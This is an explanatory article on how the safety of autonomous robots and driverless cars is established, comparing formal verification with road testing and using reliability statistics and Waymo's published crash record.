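# Safety of autonomous cyber-physical systems under disturbances and moving obstacles: formal guarantees and the limits of testing

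## What these machines are and what counts as evidence that they are safe

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software senses and acts on physical things, so its safety depends on both. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, aircraft under automatic control and delivery robots. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) describes the class as software and physical systems that interact over time, and also includes planetary rovers. *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffor, Greer et al.), written for the US standards agency NIST, also counts people as components, which suits machines with a remote human supervisor.

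Before a self-steering machine is deployed, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. They can run it and watch for failures, or describe it mathematically and prove that the description allows no failure. Some researchers hold that testing cannot be enough for a machine that meets wind, ice, faulty sensor readings and other people's movements, and that a proof should be in place before the machine trains or goes into service. That is a strong claim, and its critics can cite solid evidence from the safety records of driverless fleets.

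### A robot that has to stop

A small delivery robot on a sidewalk shows the difficulty, because people walk across its path and it must stop before it reaches them. Starship, which runs a large fleet of these robots, says its model weighs about 80 pounds without cargo and travels at about 4 miles per hour. Its competitor Serve Robotics builds a faster one, with a top speed of 11 miles per hour according to New Atlas. Serve's head of safety, Streeter (2026), reports in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that it brakes at roughly 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity.

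A robot that travels at 2 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared stops in 0.4 seconds, over a distance of 0.4 meters. If its sensors and software take 0.1 seconds to respond, it rolls another 0.2 meters before braking, so it needs 0.6 meters to stop, about one walking step.

The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into actions such as braking or steering. In a self-driving car, it consists of several programs in a row. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which one program works out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, another plans a path, and a third sends commands to the brakes, throttle and steering.

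The controller's commands change the world that its sensors then measure. For example, when a robot slows, a pedestrian may notice and step out, and the controller brakes harder once the sensors detect the pedestrian. Streeter reports that people guess where Serve's robots are heading by watching the wheels pivot, so even the steering mechanism influences where people walk. Engineers call this arrangement, in which the controller, machine and surroundings affect one another over time, a closed loop.

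An autonomous system can fail even when each of its components works. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with three components that are each easy to build: a path planner, a safety system that brakes hard when the vehicle strays from its path and gets too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels can be steered at low speed, to protect the steering gear. If the vehicle pulls out from low speed into a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, it cannot steer quickly enough to follow the curve, so it drifts toward the barrier and the safety system brakes. The lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the vehicle may end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planned paths and found the software design sound. Testing each component separately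 would not have revealed the problem.

A disturbance is an influence on the machine that the controller does not choose, such as wind, road friction or an error in the brakes. Streeter mentions snow and ice in Chicago and afternoon thunderstorms in Miami. If ice cuts the example robot's braking to 1 meter per second squared, its stopping distance grows from 0.6 to 2.2 meters, even though its software is unchanged. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 meters per second covers more than 3 meters in the time the robot takes to stop.

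That pedestrian is a moving obstacle, meaning a person, vehicle or object whose future path the machine does not control or know. Unlike ice, moving obstacles react. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), published by the Estonian broadcaster ERR, reports that a Starship robot and a city bus collided in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, injuring several people. The robot had entered a crosswalk against a red light. The bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell, according to *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026). The robot hit none of the passengers, whose injuries resulted from the driver's reasonable reaction.

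### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a precise statement that something bad never happens, such as "The robot never touches a pedestrian." That property held throughout the Tallinn incident, even though bus passengers fell. What a safety proof covers therefore depends on which bad events the engineers specify. Serve's list of ways someone could be injured includes burns from hot surfaces and electric shock as well as collisions, and a proof about collisions would not cover the first two.

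Even for collisions, the right definition of safety is not obvious. No robot can be guaranteed to avoid all of them, since someone can always run into it while it stands still. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore count only the collisions for which the robot is to blame. Their basic requirement for moving obstacles, called passive safety, is that the robot must never be moving at the moment of contact. The delivery robot, for example, must never be moving when it touches a person. However, a robot can meet this requirement by stopping abruptly in front of a vehicle that can no longer avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and define stricter versions to address it.

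Writing requirements down precisely can also reveal conflicts between them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found that Singapore's official driving handbooks advise leaving a one-meter gap when passing a parked vehicle, but also forbid crossing a solid double white line. Unless the lane is unusually wide, an autonomous car that comes up behind a badly parked vehicle on such a road cannot pass it without breaking one of these rules. A human driver can improvise, but someone must decide in advance which rule the car's program should break.

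A robot that never leaves the depot satisfies every property about collisions but does no useful work, so a second kind of requirement is needed. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its destination. The two requirements conflict because the easiest way to make a robot safer is to make it slower and more cautious. Researchers call the loss of speed or usefulness conservatism when it comes from a guarantee that allows for cases worse than those that occur. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove both kinds of property. Their liveness results show that a robot that obeys the safety conditions has some way to reach its waypoints and pass through intersections, but not that it always will.

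Safety and liveness also differ in what it takes to refute them. Corso and colleagues point out that a single counterexample is enough to show that a safety property fails. A recording of the robot rolling into someone's ankle is such a counterexample. No recording can refute "the robot eventually arrives", because the robot might still arrive after the recording stops. Engineers often get around this by adding a deadline. One of the survey's examples requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, so 100 seconds of data is enough to show whether it did.

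### Testing, simulation and proof

Corso and colleagues use a notation that makes the kinds of evidence easy to compare. In it, x is a complete history of everything the surroundings do to the robot, from the friction of the pavement to the steps of each pedestrian. (They call all of this "disturbance", a wider use of the word than the one above.) f(x) is the resulting history of states, and ψ is the safety property. The robot is safe if f(x) satisfies ψ for every x that can occur.

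A physical test uses the real f. Engineers put a robot on a sidewalk, have people walk in front of it, and record whether it stops. They don't have to model the tires or the glare on the camera, because both are real. But each run yields only one x, takes time and staff, and puts the pedestrians at some risk.

Simulation replaces the robot and its surroundings with a program that computes an approximate f. Simulated runs are cheap, so engineers can try very many histories, including ones too dangerous to stage. But equations written by people now approximate the tires and the glare. Simulation and physical testing together make up empirical testing, which means running the system, on the road or in a computer, and recording whether it fails.

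Formal verification also works on a model, and it covers every history the model allows, even if there are infinitely many. It can do this because proofs use symbols where tests need specific numbers. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of speed. A test runs the software with one maximum speed, say 2 meters per second, whereas a proof can leave the maximum as a letter V and establish the result for all speeds up to V, whatever V is. Where behavior is unknown, such as whether the pedestrian will slow down, the model includes both possibilities and the proof must cover each. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a safety property in every case the model allows.

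Formal proof also requires a more precise statement of safety than testing does. A test team can work from the instruction "The robot should not collide with obstacles" and decide afterward whether a gentle bump counts. A theorem prover, the software that constructs or checks such proofs, needs a formula that classifies every behavior as correct or faulty.

Mitsch and colleagues compare testing with verification in terms most of the field would accept. They write that testing and simulation "discover the presence of bugs, but cannot show their absence". Verification can show their absence from the model, but not that the model is realistic. They regard the methods as complementary and propose connecting them with a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the real system still behaves as the proof assumed.

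Successful stops are evidence that a system is safe, though no number of them proves that the next one will succeed. Corso and colleagues note that confidence in a system's safety grows with additional sampling that turns up no failure. The question is whether it grows fast enough to reach the level of confidence the public is entitled to.

A proof about a model applies to the real world only if its assumptions hold there. Starship said its robot in Tallinn misread the light because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Even if Starship had proved that the robot's controller never enters a crossing on red, the proof would almost certainly have assumed that the cameras reported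 the true color, so the robot would still have rolled out in front of the bus.

### The argument against relying on tests

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state that testing and simulation have often been enough to certify traditional systems but are inadequate for ensuring that autonomous systems contain no design bugs. The fuller argument, that guarantees must come before training or deployment, has three premises.

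1. Serious failures are too rare to measure in advance.
2. Disturbances and other agents produce more situations than anyone can try.
3. A controller that learns by trial and error can do harm before any test of it is complete.

One of these may fail while the others stand, so each needs its own test, and each gets one below.

Corso and colleagues observe that safety validation often comes late in development, when the machine is mature and its failures can be extremely rare. A team might test for months without seeing a failure, and still be unable to tell a robot that injures someone once in a million trips from one that does so once in ten thousand. The number of trips needed for adequate statistical evidence depends heavily on how rare a failure has to be before people will tolerate it.

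The second is about variety. If a pedestrian chooses ten times a second between walking on, stopping and turning back, five seconds allow 3⁵⁰ different histories, or about 7 × 10²³, before counting other people or wet ground. Testers also can't list every situation a robot might meet. *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on a presentation by Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun in which baby goats and aggressive drivers were among the robots' troubles. But nearly all of the pedestrian's histories differ in ways that don't matter to a robot with good brakes, and a tester needs only the ones that lead to failure. If a clever search can find those, the total number of histories matters much less.

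The third premise concerns machines that learn. In reinforcement learning, the standard form of trial and error for software, a controller tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts toward whatever scored well. A robot learning to brake this way on a real sidewalk might have to brake too late a few times first. Corso and colleagues similarly note that real-world testing in general can be too dangerous while a system is still in development. Training in a simulator puts no pedestrians at risk, but the robot may learn the wrong behavior where the simulator is inaccurate.

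If all three premises are true, they show that testing is not enough, but researchers are much less confident that proof is available. Corso and colleagues write that autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification, because methods that consider every possible execution have difficulty with large problems. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 survey, adds that the classical techniques often don't suit systems with unknown dynamics, and turns to methods that derive their guarantees from data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the narrower goal of verifying selected components and interfaces that the safety argument depends on, without completely verifying the large learned model inside.

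Companies that operate robots tend to see the matter differently. Streeter says that no autonomous system in the real world will have a perfect safety record, and that the key question is whether a company can detect incidents, understand their causes and make them less likely to recur. After the Tallinn accident, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, similarly said that there were lessons to learn, "but exceptional situations do occur" (quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). Starship sent its robots around the junction while it investigated. A defender of proof can agree with all of this and still object that the method works only after an accident has happened. Serve also analyzes hazards and tests its robots in controlled conditions before they enter a city, and it surrounds their learned software with a rule-based guardrail meant to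 keep them within fixed safety limits. That guardrail is similar to what defenders of proof want, though Streeter offers no proof that it works.

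## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

Whether testing can measure the rate of serious failures in advance depends on how rare they are and how far a fleet can drive. A short calculation gives the least driving that could be enough for a given failure rate, because it assumes the best possible result, a long run with no failures.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance λ of a failure in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. A failure is whatever harm the tester chooses to count, such as a death, an injury or a crash. The vehicle's reliability R is its chance of finishing one mile without a failure, so R = 1 − λ. Its chance of finishing two miles without a failure is R × R, and for n miles it is Rⁿ.

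Now suppose a regulator sets a maximum failure rate. A vehicle right at that maximum might still finish n miles by luck, with probability Rⁿ. If n is so large that this probability is only 5%, luck is a poor explanation for a clean run, and statisticians say the run shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the maximum. The general formula for the confidence C is:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). When λ is small, ln(R) is very close to −λ, which gives a simpler approximation:

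n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence, the system must run without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at the maximum rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The same rule applies to trips as well as miles. To show that a sidewalk robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 trips, its makers need 30,000 trips without an injury, and to show less than once in a million, they need 3 million.

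The 95% means that a vehicle failing at the maximum rate would fail at least once in 95% of such runs. It is not the probability that this particular vehicle is safe, which also depends on what engineers knew about it beforehand.

### Deaths, injuries and crashes on US roads

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. With λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode between 2009 and 2015.

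The required distance is inversely proportional to the rate, so testing claims about more frequent harms takes much less driving. For a serious-injury rate of 0.21 per million miles, the rule requires 3 / (2.1 × 10⁻⁷), or about 14 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in eight months. Reported injuries of any severity occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so they require 3.9 million miles, and reported crashes require 1.6 million. A company can therefore collect good evidence about crashes within weeks and still have almost none about deaths.

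Test fleets are too small to cover 275 million miles quickly. Ten thousand cars would do it in under seven weeks, but a company with that many cars on the road has already deployed them. Waymo's cars passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, however, was about what anyone could show before release.

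Even a car safer than human drivers may not complete 275 million miles without a death. The chance of doing so is 5% for a car exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for one twice as safe, and about 75% for one ten times as safe. If one death occurs, the same statistical method requires about 435 million miles in total. Stricter targets require more miles still. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a target of half the human death rate, adds a safety factor of two, and calculates a requirement of 844 million miles.

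### Measuring the death rate and beating human drivers

A test with no deaths gives only an upper bound on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to estimate the rate to within 20%. When random events occur independently, a count of x events typically varies by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. Setting that fraction to 0.2 gives x ≈ 96. If the cars' death rate matched that of human drivers, the 100-car fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

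Their third question was how many miles it would take to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower than the human one, about 5 billion miles gives an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion miles gives an 80% chance. The number of miles needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so an improvement of only 5% takes 215 billion miles. By the same reasoning, cars that halved the death rate would need somewhat more than a billion. A big commercial fleet might therefore drive enough to demonstrate a very large improvement, but small improvements are nearly impossible to demonstrate.

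The table shows how many miles Kalra and Paddock calculated for each kind of harm, all at 95% confidence.

| Goal of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
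| Show the rate is 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The human benchmark is uncertain too. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. A higher human death rate is easier to match, so using the 2022 figure lowers the first entry in the table from 275 million to 224 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, so a company that records every minor crash would look less safe than human drivers even if their true crash rates were equal.

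They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They recommended simulation, mathematical modeling and pilot studies, but warned that even these might not establish safety before the public starts using the cars.

### One failure in a billion flights

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets than this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. That is one failure in a billion flights, or about one in 10¹⁰ hours. Human driving at 25 miles per hour results in about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so this target is about 2,700 times stricter than matching human drivers.

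A tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for one failure. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that test budgets rarely allow for more than ten. These figures understate the testing needed, because one observed failure is weak statistical evidence. Reaching 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule would take three times as long.

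Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

### Why fixing bugs does not close the gap

When a program fails, developers normally fix the bug and carry on testing, and the program usually fails less often as they go. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and uses it to predict the failure rate of the latest version, which nobody has tested for long.

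Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. To meet the aircraft target at ten inputs a second, its failure probability per input would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The fitted curve reaches that level once developers have removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the fitted curves remain accurate far beyond the data.

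The slowdown occurs because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The ones that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Littlewood also describes tests of a command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times the estimate.

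Fixes can also introduce new bugs, which could be arbitrarily dangerous. A growth model averages over good and bad fixes, which may be acceptable for a word processor. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair.

### Why backup programs may fail together

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing several copies of a component and using the majority output. In N-version programming, the software equivalent, separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system again uses the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Moderate testing of each version would then support a very strong claim about the whole system.

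Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that testers cannot establish this. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system fails about a thousand times as often as calculated, but a tester who ran it for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure.

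Experiments with less reliable programs have repeatedly contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a missile-interception program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

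Voting still reduced failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. Single versions failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs and groups of three on an average of 131, while more than two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Backups are therefore worth having, but an engineer can't multiply their failure rates to arrive at a rate of 10⁻⁹.

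Butler and Finelli write that experiments can compare backup programs with formal verification only at low or moderate reliability. At the levels aircraft need, the choice has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can check, so the limits of testing do not establish that formal verification is better.

### What a clean record lets someone expect

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who initially treats every possible failure rate of a system as equally plausible. After watching the system run for t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put its chance of surviving another t hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 hours is 50%, but the chance of surviving another million is only about 0.1%.

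They accept that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. So they ask what someone would have to believe before testing to conclude, after a thousand hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the person must already believe there is a 46% chance that it will last that long, so the test raises the estimate by only four percentage points.

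Littlewood and Strigini also examined reliability growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining these with testing supports stronger claims, but they judged that those claims would still often fall short of real requirements by several orders of magnitude. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that this conclusion still held, although cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible. They also wrote that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, though others had credited them with one, often one failure in ten thousand or a hundred thousand demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

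### New software and new roads

The zero-failure rule multiplies the same R by itself n times, which is valid only if the system stays the same and keeps encountering the same mix of situations. Fleets routinely violate both conditions.

Jang, who studies how insurers should price driverless cars, calls each software release a discontinuous change in the insured risk. Suppose RAND's 100-car fleet receives new software every three months, so each version drives about 5.5 million miles. If nobody dies, and only the current version's miles count, the rule excludes only death rates above roughly 55 per 100 million miles, 50 times the human rate. Driving for ten years would not lower this limit, because the count restarts with every release.

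Discarding all test miles from earlier software versions may be too strict, since most updates change little, but keeping them requires a justification. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires some road testing for each version and describes reusing older data as probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because their workings are so hard to explain. A retrained network may behave differently on inputs where its developers intended no change. The argument for reuse is stronger if the car has a simple, unchanging emergency system that prevents most accidents, because the overall accident rate may then stay stable while the learned software changes.

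Moving to a new city causes a similar problem even when the software is identical. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. Downtown Phoenix may resemble downtown Austin more than it does the Phoenix suburbs, and software developed mainly on one city's streets may struggle at another's intersections. Jang analyzed 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. The resulting estimates gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46 and gave the remaining weight to the average across cities. Even with this much data, an insurer with so few cities to compare still has to rely heavily on other cities' records to assess any one of them.

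### How much prior evidence can save

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything engineers know about a car before testing it. A Bayesian assessor instead starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the car meets its target, which is what most people want to know.

Choosing the prior is difficult when tests show few or no failures, because an arbitrary choice can dominate the answer. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the method finds the least favorable prior consistent with it.

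In their main example, the target p is the human death rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The assessor believes with probability θ that the car's rate is at most ε, which is a hundred times lower. The least favorable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a car is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. The chance of n clean miles is about e^(−εn) in the first case and e^(−pn) in the second. For 95% confidence the first case must be 19 times as likely as the second, which gives:

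n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The required test mileage depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. At 90% confidence, the requirement is 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. At 10%, it is 476 million. The method reduces the testing needed only if the assessor starts out at least about 50% confident, and an assessor who is 95% confident needs no test miles at all.

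The saving also does little for the strictest targets. With the same 90% prior confidence, the aircraft system would still need about 850,000 years of failure-free operation. If deaths occur, Zhao and colleagues' method requires more driving than RAND's calculation. With 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to show a rate 20% below the human one, compared with about 5 billion in RAND's calculation.

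The same method can measure how much past driving counts as evidence when a car's location or software changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and its maker wants to deploy it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required. The 20% doubt allows a worst case in which the car is nearly faultless in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second, and no amount of driving in the first can rule this out. The results are the same for a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities.

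Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, found that test evidence loses value in a similar way when the season changes. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and past a certain point, more winter driving adds almost no evidence about safety in summer.

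A log might record that a car's safety monitor made four mistakes, but not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real hazard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that assessors who try to use such logs conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The paper also describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy in stages, starting with few vehicles and adding more as safe miles accumulate. Staged deployment limits the harm from a mistaken prior, but some of the evidence then comes from exposing the public to the system.

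The prior has to come from evidence other than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of a simple emergency system that can stop the car without machine learning. Formal proof can therefore reduce how much driving is needed, if assessors know how far to trust it. To justify 90% confidence, they would want to know how often systems with similar proofs turned out to be faulty in service. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting those figures.

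## What the driverless-car record shows

Waymo runs robotaxis on public streets with nobody at the wheel and publishes how far they drive and how often they crash. They crash far less often than human drivers do, which is the strongest argument against requiring proof of safety before deployment. Waymo seems to have achieved this mainly by testing the cars, monitoring them on the road and fixing what went wrong.

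### 271 million miles

Waymo's latest published data, which run through June 2026, cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
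|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer crashes) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer) |

The 95% figure implies only three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. By luck, the count could easily have been one or six, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 crashes would be 85% below the human benchmark, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap. For the cars to be no safer than human drivers, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high.

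Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none about 15% of the time.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, divided by the miles people drive there. Crash rates are higher in dense districts than in quiet ones, so Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. Waymo's own count includes every crash in which another road user or object makes contact with a moving or temporarily stopped Waymo car, whoever caused it, and rates each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved.

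The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, and the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would make its fleet look much worse than it is.

Waymo corrects for unreported human crashes in the any-injury category, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The serious-injury benchmark isn't corrected this way, which probably makes it too favorable to human drivers. However, missing data favors Waymo in that category, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

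Waymo's cars drive about four times as large a share of their miles overnight as the average driver does, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The benchmark does not adjust for the higher crash rates at night, which biases the comparison against Waymo. Empty cars bias it in Waymo's favor because they have nobody inside to injure, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from California data that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag results show the same 82% reduction.

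The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a stricter comparison, drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers overall, so newer cars explain little of the gap. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

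*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, analyzed 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and found significantly lower rates of serious, airbag and injury crashes than among human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers, although a rare type could be somewhat more common without being detected at this mileage.

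The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, provides an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% possibly qualified, since companies had to report even trivial contacts. Waymo's driverless cars had crashes of this kind 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas.

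This estimate is lower than Waymo's, but it covers milder crashes and an earlier period, and it relies on human judgment about each crash description. It also uses mileage figures from Waymo. US law does not require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel, so the IIHS team could not calculate a rate for any other fleet. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

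Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's newer data, front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of roughly 183 injury crashes. The controller can prevent most of the crashes it would cause, but has much less influence over a driver approaching from behind.

Waymo's very large mileage in Phoenix and Los Angeles is good evidence about how its cars handle traffic, but the record contains much less evidence about disturbances. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crashes nor the benchmark show how the cars handle snow, and there is almost no evidence about ice.

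### Deaths

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles does not mean it has nearly passed Kalra and Paddock's test for showing that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. The test requires 275 million miles without a death, all driven by a system that stays the same.

At least two fatal crashes had involved Waymo's driverless cars by June 2026. With two deaths, the same statistical method requires about 578 million miles. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, which is not meaningfully different from two. The comparison is rough and probably unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, while a count by vehicle counts it once for every car in the crash. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it reports them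 only together with serious injuries.

Waymo's system has also changed over time, but Waymo pools crashes from all its software and hardware releases because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so one release in use for three months would cover about 52 million. If nobody died, that would rule out only death rates more than five times the human rate. A release could complete the 14 million miles needed to check for serious injuries in less than four weeks, but only by driving among the public.

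The details of the fatal crashes are more informative than their number. In San Francisco in January 2025, the Waymo was stationary when the crash happened, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the company's report to the regulator. In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

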